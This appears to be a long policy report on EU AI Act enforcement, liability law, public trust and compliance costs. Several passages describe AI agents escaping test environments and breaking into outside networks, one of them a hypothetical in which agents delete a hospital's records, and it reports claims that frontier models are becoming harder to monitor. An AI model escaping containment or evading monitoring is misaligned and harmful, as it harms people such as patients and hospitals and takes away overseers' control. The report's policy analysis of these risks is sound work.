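The AI Office sent one set of requests, about safety and security, to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). It asked how these companies secure their models, including whether they run them in environments the models cannot escape. It also asked how they use outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

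The other set went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office asked them for those summaries and to explain how they comply with copyright law.

The Commission has not named the recipients, and the published numbers conflict. The guide on Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, while AFP's report in The New Indian Express puts the total at over 30 requests. By either count, most requests probably concerned copyright, because few companies develop the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also describes an avalanche of copyright requests.

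The imbalance is understandable, because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, while only a specialist can judge whether it has tested properly for loss of control. But the copyright duties are not part of the frontier rules, so the count of 30 requests overstates how much the AI Office has done to enforce those rules.

The Commission's language soon became tougher. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, recall a model. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

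On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. If that is right, the dialogue the AI Office prefers had failed within months to get it enough information from two of the most important developers.

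"Investigating" may overstate what the Commission had done. Almost four weeks later, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible, as ECO reports in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She spoke of formal proceedings as still to come.

In the same conversation, on 9 November, she said that every company had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

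The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen admitted that the Commission did not have the full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Neither more staff in Brussels nor shorter deadlines in the Code would fix this weakness in incident reporting, because a company cannot report an attack it has not noticed. The August questions about monitoring were therefore at least as important as those about the incidents.

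In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French organisation CeSIA urged EU leaders to follow the requests with compulsory evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Stuart Russell and two MEPs joined them. Uuk reports that they also asked for staff and tools to verify what developers tell the AI Office, for example about the computing power they use and the results of their own tests. This demand was more useful than the call for penalties, because if the AI Office cannot check answers, it has only replaced voluntary assurances with compulsory ones, although a false compulsory answer can at least lead to a fine.

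By early December, Touzet's period of three to six months was more than half over. The AI Office had not been passive: it had used its first power within about three weeks and sent sharper questions eleven weeks later. But it had not used any power beyond Article 91, and its workload was growing. On 2 December the ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent took effect, and the AI Office shares enforcement of the ban with national authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to Apple, Google and Meta the same day, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, not the frontier rules.

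### Capacity and political will

Brando Benifei told AFP that the Act had correctly anticipated agents escaping human control. But he said the AI Office's staff fell far short of what the risks required, and that the office needed political backing and "operational independence".

Axel Voss was blunter, saying on a POLITICO podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Voss is an ally of von der Leyen from the same German party, so opposition politics does not explain his criticism.

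Virkkunen has mostly defended the Act. In June she argued that it already covered AI agents and did not need updating, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). In the autumn she told a conference that the Act gave the EU a strong basis for dealing with agents and that the Commission would keep enforcing it. Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose".

Apart from a dispute over liability and testing, this does not address Benifei and Voss's question, which was whether the Commission would use the law quickly and with enough staff. Regnier's best reply was that the rules had already forced companies to give regulators information, but he declined to say what the Commission had learned. Confidentiality may require him to withhold this while the AI Office is still studying the companies' answers, but it means MEPs have to trust that those answers are useful.

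Even with more staff, the AI Office may not be willing to enforce the rules fully against American companies. An EU official told AFP, on condition of anonymity, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against them because Europe depends on their technology. One unnamed official's comment is weak evidence of a policy, but American pressure on the EU is real. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences.

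The Commission imposed that fine despite months of threats, which also counts against the official's prediction. But the Google case concerned how a search and advertising company behaved in its markets. Removing a leading AI model would interrupt services that European companies use every day, and the Commission would be blamed. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with Washington. Benifei's call for operational independence addresses this conflict.

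A compulsory evaluation would be much easier politically than a fine or a recall, since European customers would keep the product and the developer would lose no sales. It would also give the AI Office evidence independent of the company's own account. The US government can still obstruct an evaluation, as it did when its export controls delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model by months.

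## What gap did the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leave?

*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports Brando Benifei's point that the AI Act's fines can punish a breach without compensating its victims. Fines go into public funds, so if a model under test broke into a hospital's computers and the Commission fined the developer, the hospital would receive none of the money. Liability makes a company pay the people it has harmed, usually after they sue it in a national court.

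Liability also gives developers a reason to be careful even when the AI Office lacks the staff to investigate, because victims have their own motive to do so. But it works only if victims have a realistic chance of winning. The AI Liability Directive was meant to improve that chance.

### What the Commission proposed

In most national systems, a victim who sues must prove that somebody acted wrongly and that the wrongful act caused damage. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which updates its September 2022 text, argues that AI can make proving this prohibitively expensive. AI systems are complex and opaque, so a victim may not be able to tell which company to sue.

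The Commission did not propose any new ground for liability. Victims would still have had to sue under national law and show fault, but with two kinds of help, whose different scope appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*:

- **Disclosure of evidence.** A court could order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.
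- **A presumption of causation.** This applied to any AI system. If a victim proved that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, and that the system's output had caused the damage, the court could presume that the breach had led to the output. For systems that were not high-risk, it could do so only if the victim would otherwise face excessive difficulty. The company could always try to disprove the link.

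For example, hiring software might reject a job applicant after its maker skipped the required checks for bias. Under the directive, the applicant would have had to prove that the maker skipped the checks and that the rejection caused a loss, but not how better checks would have changed the software's ranking.

The proposal suited frontier models less well, because a general-purpose model is not usually a high-risk system. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that a September 2024 study for Parliament recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and combining fault-based liability with strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful.

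### Why the Commission withdrew it

In February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it withdrew the text later that year. Henna Virkkunen told MEPs in April that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing more rules, Euronews reported. She also preferred regulations, which apply identically everywhere, to directives, which each country implements in its own way. That preference is an objection to the proposal's form, not its aim. The Brussels think tank CEPS had already argued for a regulation in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025).

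The Commission has since put more of the blame on national governments. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, told Parliament in October 2026 that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward". This fits the lack of progress after 2022, but Parliament had not adopted a position either. According to Stieffatre, in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Parliament's rapporteur, Axel Voss, was still planning his first draft for June 2025 and did not expect votes before early 2026. The Commission therefore gave up on the directive before Parliament and the Council had begun to negotiate.

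Voss blamed the withdrawal on pressure from industry lobbyists, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. Companies opposed the directive, but so did many MEPs. In February Parliament's internal market committee voted to keep working on the rules. On 20 May it rejected the Commission's text by 32 votes to 15, as Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports. Voss and Benifei unsuccessfully asked the Commission to revive the directive in its next simplification package. The legal affairs committee, which led Parliament's work on the directive, later decided against taking the Commission to court over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

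### What the Product Liability Directive covers

Opponents called the AI Liability Directive superfluous because of the revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). The revised directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defects, whether or not they were at fault. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, so both regimes will apply for some time, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out.

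This law's evidence rules are more generous to claimants than the withdrawn directive's. Anyone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure, whether or not the product is high-risk. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but too technically complex to prove.

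In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, Lagodinsky and Vogelezang (2026) overlook much of this when they write that "no one is legally responsible" for what chatbots say. They cite the case of an American teenager who took his own life after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and whose parents are suing OpenAI. In Europe, the new rules cover death and medically recognised psychological harm, so parents in that position could bring a claim if the product reached the market after 8 December, though they would have to show that it was defective.

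The Product Liability Directive limits who can claim compensation and for what. Only natural persons can claim, so companies and hospitals cannot. The damage must be death, injury, harm to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that is not for professional use. The directive therefore does not cover the loss of a job offer because of biased software.

### A model escapes into a hospital

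Suppose an American developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. Agents running on the model escape the test environment, enter a European hospital's network and delete some records. The hospital postpones operations, and a patient suffers lasting injury because of the delay. A small company that handles the hospital's billing also loses its data.

The patient can sue the developer under the Product Liability Directive, which covers injury. But a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a test in a Californian laboratory almost certainly does not qualify. The patient would have a better argument if the developer had tested the model in Europe or was already using it there for its own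 business.

The hospital and the billing company cannot use the Product Liability Directive, and could not even if the model had been on sale for a year. They have to sue under national law, normally that of the country where the damage occurred, and so does the patient if the developer's defence succeeds. In most countries they must show that the developer was careless, for example because its engineers left the test environment connected to the internet, but the logs that would prove this belong to the developer. The outcome may also vary by country. Italian law, for instance, requires anyone who carries on a dangerous activity to prove that they took all suitable precautions, and an Italian court might treat a test of hacking agents as dangerous.

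| | The patient | The hospital and the billing company | What the 2022 proposal would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to sue | The developer, and any contractor that ran the test | The same | Nothing |
| On what ground | Product liability, if the model was on the market or in service in the EU; otherwise fault under national law | Fault under national law | Nothing |
| Proof of wrongdoing | A defect under product liability; carelessness under national law | Carelessness | Little, because the right to evidence covered only high-risk systems |
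| Proof of cause | That the defect or carelessness led to the injury | That the carelessness led to the loss | The court might have presumed that the carelessness led to the model's behaviour, but not that the behaviour caused the damage |

The presumption of causation would have helped the victims, because without it the developer could argue that the model would have escaped even from a well-built test environment. But their main difficulty is finding out what the engineers did wrong, and the 2022 proposal would have done almost nothing about that. The withdrawal hurt the rejected job applicant more than the hospital. Reviving the old text would therefore be a poor response to the incidents of summer 2026, even though they are why many MEPs want liability rules back.

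### Does the AI Act apply to testing?

In September 2026, Benifei, Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and Michael McNamara called for an "AI Liability Act", according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*. Benifei and three other MEPs also submitted written question E-10-2026-003743 to the Commission. They argued that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected, AFP reported in The New Indian Express. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected this, saying the Commission could enforce the AI Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

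Article 2(8) of the Act supports the MEPs because it excludes from the Act research, testing and development that take place before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A lawyer for the Commission might argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the model is inside somebody else's network, but the definition hardly fits an escape.

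The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the computing threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. These provisions would make little sense if the Act did not cover a model until its release.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also requires tests before release. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so it helps the Commission only if Article 55 already covers such tests.

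The two articles fit together if the Act does not regulate the test but requires the provider to account for it when releasing the model. The Commission could then demand documents about an escape and object if the provider had not dealt with the cause. It could not fine a company merely for a careless test of a model that never reached the European market. On this reading, the MEPs' claim is too broad, and Regnier's is broader still because he applied it to any provider. No EU court has yet settled the point.

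In a document on IPEX, a database shared by Europe's parliaments, the Commission promises guidance on what it calls the Act's "research exemptions". Its examples are medicines and medical devices, which suggests that it was not thinking of escaped agents. According to Jahangir, the EU's scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use. Such models could stay outside the Act for a long time if it applies only after release.

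Enforcing the Act, as in Regnier's answer, would not pay for the hospital's lost records. It could help the hospital indirectly, because fault is often easier to prove in a national court when the victim can show that a company broke a safety law.

### The October debate

The question came up in the full Parliament on 22 October 2026, during a debate about global AI governance. Van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI developers with the makers of faulty electronics: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She said people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable.

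For products on the market, the revised Product Liability Directive already does much of what Van Sparrentak asked for. Her comparison fits the summer's incidents less well, because they resemble a charger that explodes in the factory and burns down the house next door. Product liability does not help that neighbour. She seems aware of this, since she wants the new act to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

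Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Social Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be reinstated. Arba Kokalari of the European People's Party replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, and that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" if they wanted more regulation. Parts of the Act are not yet in force, partly because the AI Omnibus, which Kokalari negotiated for Parliament, postponed them. The Act also gives victims no right to compensation, so it cannot replace a liability law, however strictly the Commission enforces it.

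The People's Party and the Social Democrats both support von der Leyen's Commission, so the exchange exposed a split in her majority. But the groups are also divided internally. Voss, who sits with Kokalari in the People's Party, called in the same debate for liability requirements as part of an international agreement. McNamara, Kokalari's co-rapporteur on the Omnibus, is a liberal who signed up to the call for an AI Liability Act.

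### The case against new rules

The technology industry's main argument is that the Product Liability Directive already deals with the problem. BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* reports that the internal market committee's draft opinion of 2025 added two objections: new rules were premature before the AI Act and the revised directive took effect, and the Commission's impact assessment relied on hypothetical cases. Kokalari and her colleague Andreas Schwab had also asked the Commission how the proposed AI Liability Directive would affect small firms and start-ups, according to Vixio's *MEPs Challenge Commission On AI Overregulation*. A large developer can insure itself or survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a start-up.

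Waiting made sense for products on the market, because nobody yet knew how courts would use the new presumptions. It makes less sense for companies and hospitals, which cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive however well it works. The complaint that the cases were hypothetical is also weaker since the break-ins of 2026, which showed that testing can cause harm. But the break-ins don't show that a European court would refuse to compensate the victims.

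Supporters of liability rules claim that businesses would benefit too. The European Commission cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the obstacle named most often. It estimated that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, mainly by reducing differences between national laws. Both figures predate ChatGPT, and the second is a forecast that nobody could test once the Commission had withdrawn the proposal. Zenner, in *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, argues that clear rules would let insurers price a risk that is now uncertain. He advises Voss, so he is defending his employer's project, but a small company building on another firm's model does have reason to want the developer to share the cost of compensation.

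Some developers may accept new liability rules. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would cover few companies other than the largest developers, which removes much of the concern about start-ups.

Strict liability for such tests would solve the hospital's problem most directly, since the hospital would have to prove only that the model did the damage. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reports that a July 2025 study for Parliament found neither directive adequate and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems. The case for strict liability is stronger in testing than in ordinary use, because the developer alone chooses the test and builds the barriers. Careful developers would sometimes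 have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented, but otherwise the hospital would bear those losses.

Parliament has continued to pursue the idea but has not turned it into law. In October its constitutional affairs committee proposed adding a principle of liability for AI harm to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to Таралеж's *ЕП*, a Bulgarian news report. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that Parliament then adopted the wider resolution on AI and democracy by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution does not bind the Commission, and only the Commission can propose a new liability law.

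## Does safety regulation make customers more willing to use AI?

Supporters of liability rules say the rules would benefit businesses as well as victims. European officials and some MEPs make a similar claim about safety regulation in general. They argue that rules make people trust AI, that people who trust it use it more, and that wider use raises productivity and gives European suppliers a bigger market. There is good evidence that Europeans want AI regulated, but much less evidence that regulation changes how much they use it.

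### Who makes the claim

Henna Virkkunen argued repeatedly in the autumn of 2026 that regulation can support innovation by building trust. At the RAID conference in Brussels on 29 September, she answered the American objection that international rules would hold back innovation. According to the Armenian news site Mitk.am, she said that regulation also gives innovation a good basis if it is innovation-friendly, because people then trust the technology. Two weeks later in Dublin, she called trust the fundamental basis of innovation and said that safety and innovation reinforce each other, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026).

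The condition she set in Brussels limits her argument. If only innovation-friendly rules have this effect, nobody can use the argument to defend a particular rule without first showing that the rule is innovation-friendly, which her critics dispute.

National governments have used similar language. Infobae's *Irlanda impulsa una hoja de ruta europea para una IA segura* (2026) reports that several member states at the Dublin summit backed a declaration on trustworthy, safe and sovereign AI, which aims to speed up adoption and build citizens' trust. In November, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) expressed governments' wish to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption".

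Nanna-Louise Linde, a Microsoft vice-president, also told a Brussels conference that "people will only use technology that they trust", according to IO+'s *Regulate to compete* (2026). She was talking about good security, which a company can praise without supporting any particular law. At the same event, Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP, said Europe should build "AI that people trust, with governance embedded from the start".

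Rights groups and researchers often defend the rules without claiming that they attract customers. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI compared safety rules to a car's brakes to argue that a good engineer can innovate within the rules. The European AI & Society Fund bases its case on people's rights and complains that the "regulation hinders innovation" narrative is an obstacle.

### Does regulation create trust?

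Europeans clearly support regulation. In the 2026 Eurobarometer survey on digital policy, 80% agreed that AI development should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints. Only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible even at some risk to safety, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026). The wording is better than in many polls because both statements mention a drawback. But the drawback of regulation falls on developers, and respondents were not asked whether they would accept a more expensive product or a later release.

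People who want AI to be regulated can still distrust it once it is. The most detailed evidence on the link between regulation and trust comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which helped to fund it. The study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Interviews ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

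In the survey, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws, regulations or policies governed its responsible use. This figure is not decisive, because nearly every other assurance, from staff training to accuracy checks, got a similar response, and it is easy to agree that one more safeguard would help. Assurance by an independent third party, which is closest to the outside evaluation in the Code of Practice, came last of the eight options at 74%.

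Gillespie and colleagues also measured whether people thought existing rules were good enough, by averaging their answers to four statements, such as that "the current law helps ensure" that the use of AI is safe. This average correlated strongly with trust in AI, at 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with use was 0.45, so views on the rules account for about a fifth of the variation in use.

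In their statistical model, institutional factors predicted trust better than anything else, with a weight of 0.62, against 0.23 for the benefits people expected and −0.08 for the risks they perceived. The study calls these factors "drivers" of trust. But there are several reasons not to read the model as proof that better laws produce more trust:

- The institutional factor combines views on the law with confidence in companies, universities, hospitals and governments, so the weight of 0.62 does not belong to regulation alone.
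- One of the four statements was that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with AI. Somebody who feels comfortable with AI already comes close to trusting it, so part of the correlation is built into the question.
- The researchers asked about the rules and about trust at the same time. People who like AI may simply assume that the rules are fine.

The last explanation is quite likely, because 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of any, although the AI Act had entered into force there a few months earlier. People who have not heard of a law probably judge whether it is adequate by their general attitude to technology or government.

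Defenders can fairly reply that regulation can create trust by making a product safer, whether or not the public has heard of it. Few airline passengers could name the law on aircraft maintenance, yet they board because crashes are rare, which is partly due to that law. But building such trust takes years, and the frontier rules have applied only since August 2025.

So far the AI Act has not made Europeans visibly more confident. About a third of Germans and French people considered existing rules adequate, compared with 29% of Americans, who have no comparable federal law. On the study's measure of change over time, the German share fell from 41% to 31% between 2022 and 2024, while the EU was negotiating and adopting the Act. This is an early test, since none of the Act's provisions applied until February 2025 and ChatGPT had raised new worries. But it shows that passing a law is not enough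 to reassure people.

### Do people avoid AI they distrust?

Many people use AI without trusting it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 54% were wary of trusting AI systems, but 66% used them regularly. In the richer countries, only 39% trusted AI, but 58% used it. The researchers suggest this is because people doubt that AI is safe and secure but have more faith in its technical ability to give useful answers. Someone can worry about AI in general and still use a chatbot to translate a letter.

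In the 17 countries that the researchers had surveyed before, the share of people who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks fell from 50% in 2022 to 41% in 2024, while employees reported using AI more over the same period. This is a serious problem for the claim that trust determines adoption. The pattern suggests that people started using AI because the products had become more useful, and became more worried as they saw more of them.

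The objection can be overstated, because many Europeans still don't use these tools. According to a summary of Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), 32.7% of people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months. That is well below the figure from Melbourne, which covers AI tools more broadly. In the Eurobarometer survey, half of respondents said they never used generative AI at work. Distrust might matter more to these people than to those who already use chatbots.

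Their reasons are partly about trust. The European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reports that the main barriers were privacy or data protection (39%), accuracy (36%), and ethical issues or misuse (32%). Others said they saw no need for AI.

The frontier rules do little about the first two worries. Data protection law covers privacy, and a model that passes every test for biological weapons can still invent a legal precedent. The rules are more relevant to the worry about misuse, but they cover dangers such as attacks on power grids, while people worried about misuse may be thinking of deepfakes. The Commission published these figures before the incidents of July 2026, which may have made more people worry about losing control of AI agents. Virkkunen told her Dublin audience that the incidents had damaged trust in AI. Even so, a law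 that prevents catastrophes is not an obvious way to reassure customers who want correct answers and private conversations.

More trust does not always help productivity either. Two in three employees in the Melbourne study said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Over half also reported benefits such as greater efficiency. A company gains when its staff trust a reliable system and check an unreliable one, so a safety rule that leads staff to stop checking could cost the company money.

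### Why do companies hold back?

Companies matter more than private users to the productivity argument. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports Eurostat's finding that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. That was 6.5 percentage points more than a year earlier, and up from 7.7% in 2021. The frontier rules came too late to explain much of this rise or the low adoption before it.

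Europe is usually said to trail the United States in business adoption of AI, and lobbyists blame the AI Act. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* partly accepts this explanation but puts more weight on scarce capital and skills, citing OECD figures showing that American companies received about three-quarters of the world's AI venture capital in 2025. The size of the gap depends on what is counted. For example, Eurostat leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, while the US Census Bureau's main survey of businesses includes them.

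Differences between EU countries are more informative because the AI Act is the same in all of them. The table compares Eurostat's 2025 figures with the share of each country's respondents in the Melbourne study who considered existing rules adequate.

| Country | Companies using AI | People who consider the rules adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | 36% |
| Finland | 38% | 23% |
| Sweden | 35% | 26% |
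| Greece | 9% | 35% |
| Poland | 8% | 47% |
| Romania | 5% | 47% |

A Danish company is about eight times as likely to use AI as a Romanian one under the same law. Finland has one of the EU's highest adoption rates but very low confidence in the rules, and Finns were also the most likely of the 47 nations surveyed to say that AI needs regulation (86%). If confidence in regulation were a main cause of adoption, we would expect some sign of it here, but the pattern is the reverse. This does not show that dissatisfaction with the law encourages adoption, because the Nordic countries are also richer and more digital, and these are the opinions of the public rather than of managers.

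Eurostat also asked companies that had considered AI why they did not use it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that 70% lacked relevant expertise, 54% found the legal consequences unclear, 53% had concerns about data protection and privacy, and 18% thought AI would not be useful. Both sides can cite the figure on legal consequences, since a company may be confused because there are rules or because the rules aren't clear enough.

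These percentages cover only the companies that had considered using AI, which BCCI says elsewhere were just 11.1% of EU companies. That figure must exclude the 20% already using it. Those deterred by legal uncertainty therefore make up about 6% of all companies. Almost 70% neither use AI nor have considered it, and most of them probably need a reason to be interested, or staff who know what AI could do, before they need reassurance about safety.

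Large customers may not rely on trust at all. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start. According to The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS was a Glastonbury*, he recommends limited permissions, constant monitoring and an off switch. Microsoft sells security products, so the advice suits its business. But a company that follows the advice needs a regulator's assurance less, because it has prepared for the model to fail.

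### What would count as evidence of cause

To show that regulation raises adoption, researchers would have to compare customers who differ only in whether a rule protects them. They would also have to measure what the customers do, because people who approve of a safety label in a survey may ignore it when they buy.

The simplest test would be an experiment in which a large employer offers all its offices the same AI assistant and tells a random half that independent experts have tested the underlying model as EU law requires. If those offices used the assistant more than the others over the following months, the information about regulation would be the likely cause. The experiment would not measure the slower effect of regulation making products safer, which would reach both groups.

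The staggered start of the high-risk duties could help researchers test whether regulation increases adoption. The duties will apply to uses such as recruitment eight months before they apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. If adoption sped up in the first group and not in the second, the rules might be part of the reason, although eight months is short and the two markets differ. The frontier rules are harder to test because they took effect for all the most capable models at once. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, so researchers could check whether European customers moved away from its models faster than customers elsewhere. They would have to separate that from any change in the quality of the models.

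Neither the Melbourne study nor the Eurostat survey makes this kind of comparison. They can show what people want and what companies say holds them back, but not how many customers companies have gained because of a safety rule.

### Who would gain from the trust?

If the frontier rules do lead customers to trust the most capable models, much of the direct benefit would go to the companies that make them, most of which are American. For example, if a bank starts using ChatGPT because Brussels supervises OpenAI, OpenAI gains a customer. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the safety questions of August 2026 went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. The Next Web reports that European companies buy AI almost entirely from American cloud providers.

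A common standard also makes it harder for a European developer to stand out on safety. A company can charge more for safety when its rivals are less safe or cannot prove that they are safe. If every leading developer has to pass the same tests, customers choose on quality and price instead.

Defenders can answer that European companies gain as users of AI. A Dutch start-up that builds on an American model needs its customers to trust both companies, and supervision of the American developer gives the start-up something to show those customers. Productivity also rises where people use AI, whoever built it. This is a good answer to the charge that the rules serve only American companies, but defenders who use it give up the claim that the rules create a market for European models.

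Geese called adopting foreign models "a game we will never win" and wants Europe to lead with its own AI for drug discovery and climate data. She has some support in the Eurobarometer, where 58% said they would switch to a European digital provider even at a slightly higher cost, mainly for security and reliability or better protection of personal data. But few people have to act on such answers, and a rule that applies equally to American and European providers gives them no particular reason to choose a European one. Virkkunen also wants Europe to speed up work on its own models, which takes investment as well as regulation.

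The defenders have a stronger economic argument, that the rules protect the reputation of the whole market. Customers can't easily tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one, so an accident at one developer can put them off the others. A developer that cuts corners keeps the savings but shares the damage with its competitors, including European ones. A legal minimum for safety limits such corner-cutting, and it could be worth having even if no customer buys a product because of it.

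That benefit depends on the rules preventing accidents. They did not prevent the incidents of July 2026, although the Commission could not yet enforce them.

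## Do the frontier rules hold European companies back?

Safety rules may protect the reputation of the whole AI market, but companies have to pay to comply with them, and a European challenger may feel the cost more than an American giant. Arba Kokalari argued against more regulation in Parliament's October 2026 debate, partly on the grounds that European developers were falling behind their American and Chinese competitors. Soares reports her saying that if Europe wants to shape the global rules, "we must also lead in developing AI".

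Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, replied to her by pointing to the AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. Those escapes are a good reason to have safeguards, but they don't answer her objection, because a law can make people safer and still leave European developers further behind.

### What companies complain about

A company has to read the law, hire people who understand it and write the required documents before it earns anything from a product. This costs much the same whether the company has ten customers or ten million. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports complaints of this kind from 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in autumn 2025. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana Technologies, said a start-up in her field has to hire a regulatory officer on the same day as its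 chief technology officer. The bank N26 found that about 90% of one assessment under the AI Act repeated what German banking rules already required.

Some interviewees also thought the Act helped their largest competitors. Customers assume that companies like Microsoft and Adobe comply with the law, so they choose them over small suppliers whose compliance they would have to check. If that happens often, a law meant partly to restrain large American companies helps them win customers.

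Uncertainty about the rules also causes problems for companies. Doreen Soeder of Tiplu, a German company that makes software for hospitals, described tenders that require a product to meet all legal requirements "currently and in the future", which nobody can safely promise. An unnamed European AI company said the rules that began in August 2025 should have started two years later, to give everyone time to work out what they meant. Interviewees also reported that investors were becoming more sceptical of AI start-ups.

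Carsten Kraus, another interviewee, thought the Act would be a good law if it applied worldwide, but a disaster for Europe's economy if it applied only in Europe. This is partly wrong about the frontier rules, since an American developer that sells its model in Europe has the same duties as a French one. But the American developer can skip Europe or launch there later, which a French developer can hardly do in its home market.

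The interviews show what kinds of problems companies have, but not how common those problems are. The researchers chose participants for variety, and the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported the study and gave them access to its networks.

Most of the complaints also concern the high-risk regime. A companion white paper, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), concludes that the AI Act "is not the main obstacle" for companies and that they struggle most with overlapping EU laws, particularly those on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Medical-device law has little bearing on a company that only trains models. European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) similarly attributes higher costs and slower innovation to duplicate assessments and uneven enforcement across member states.

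### Which laws delay products in Europe?

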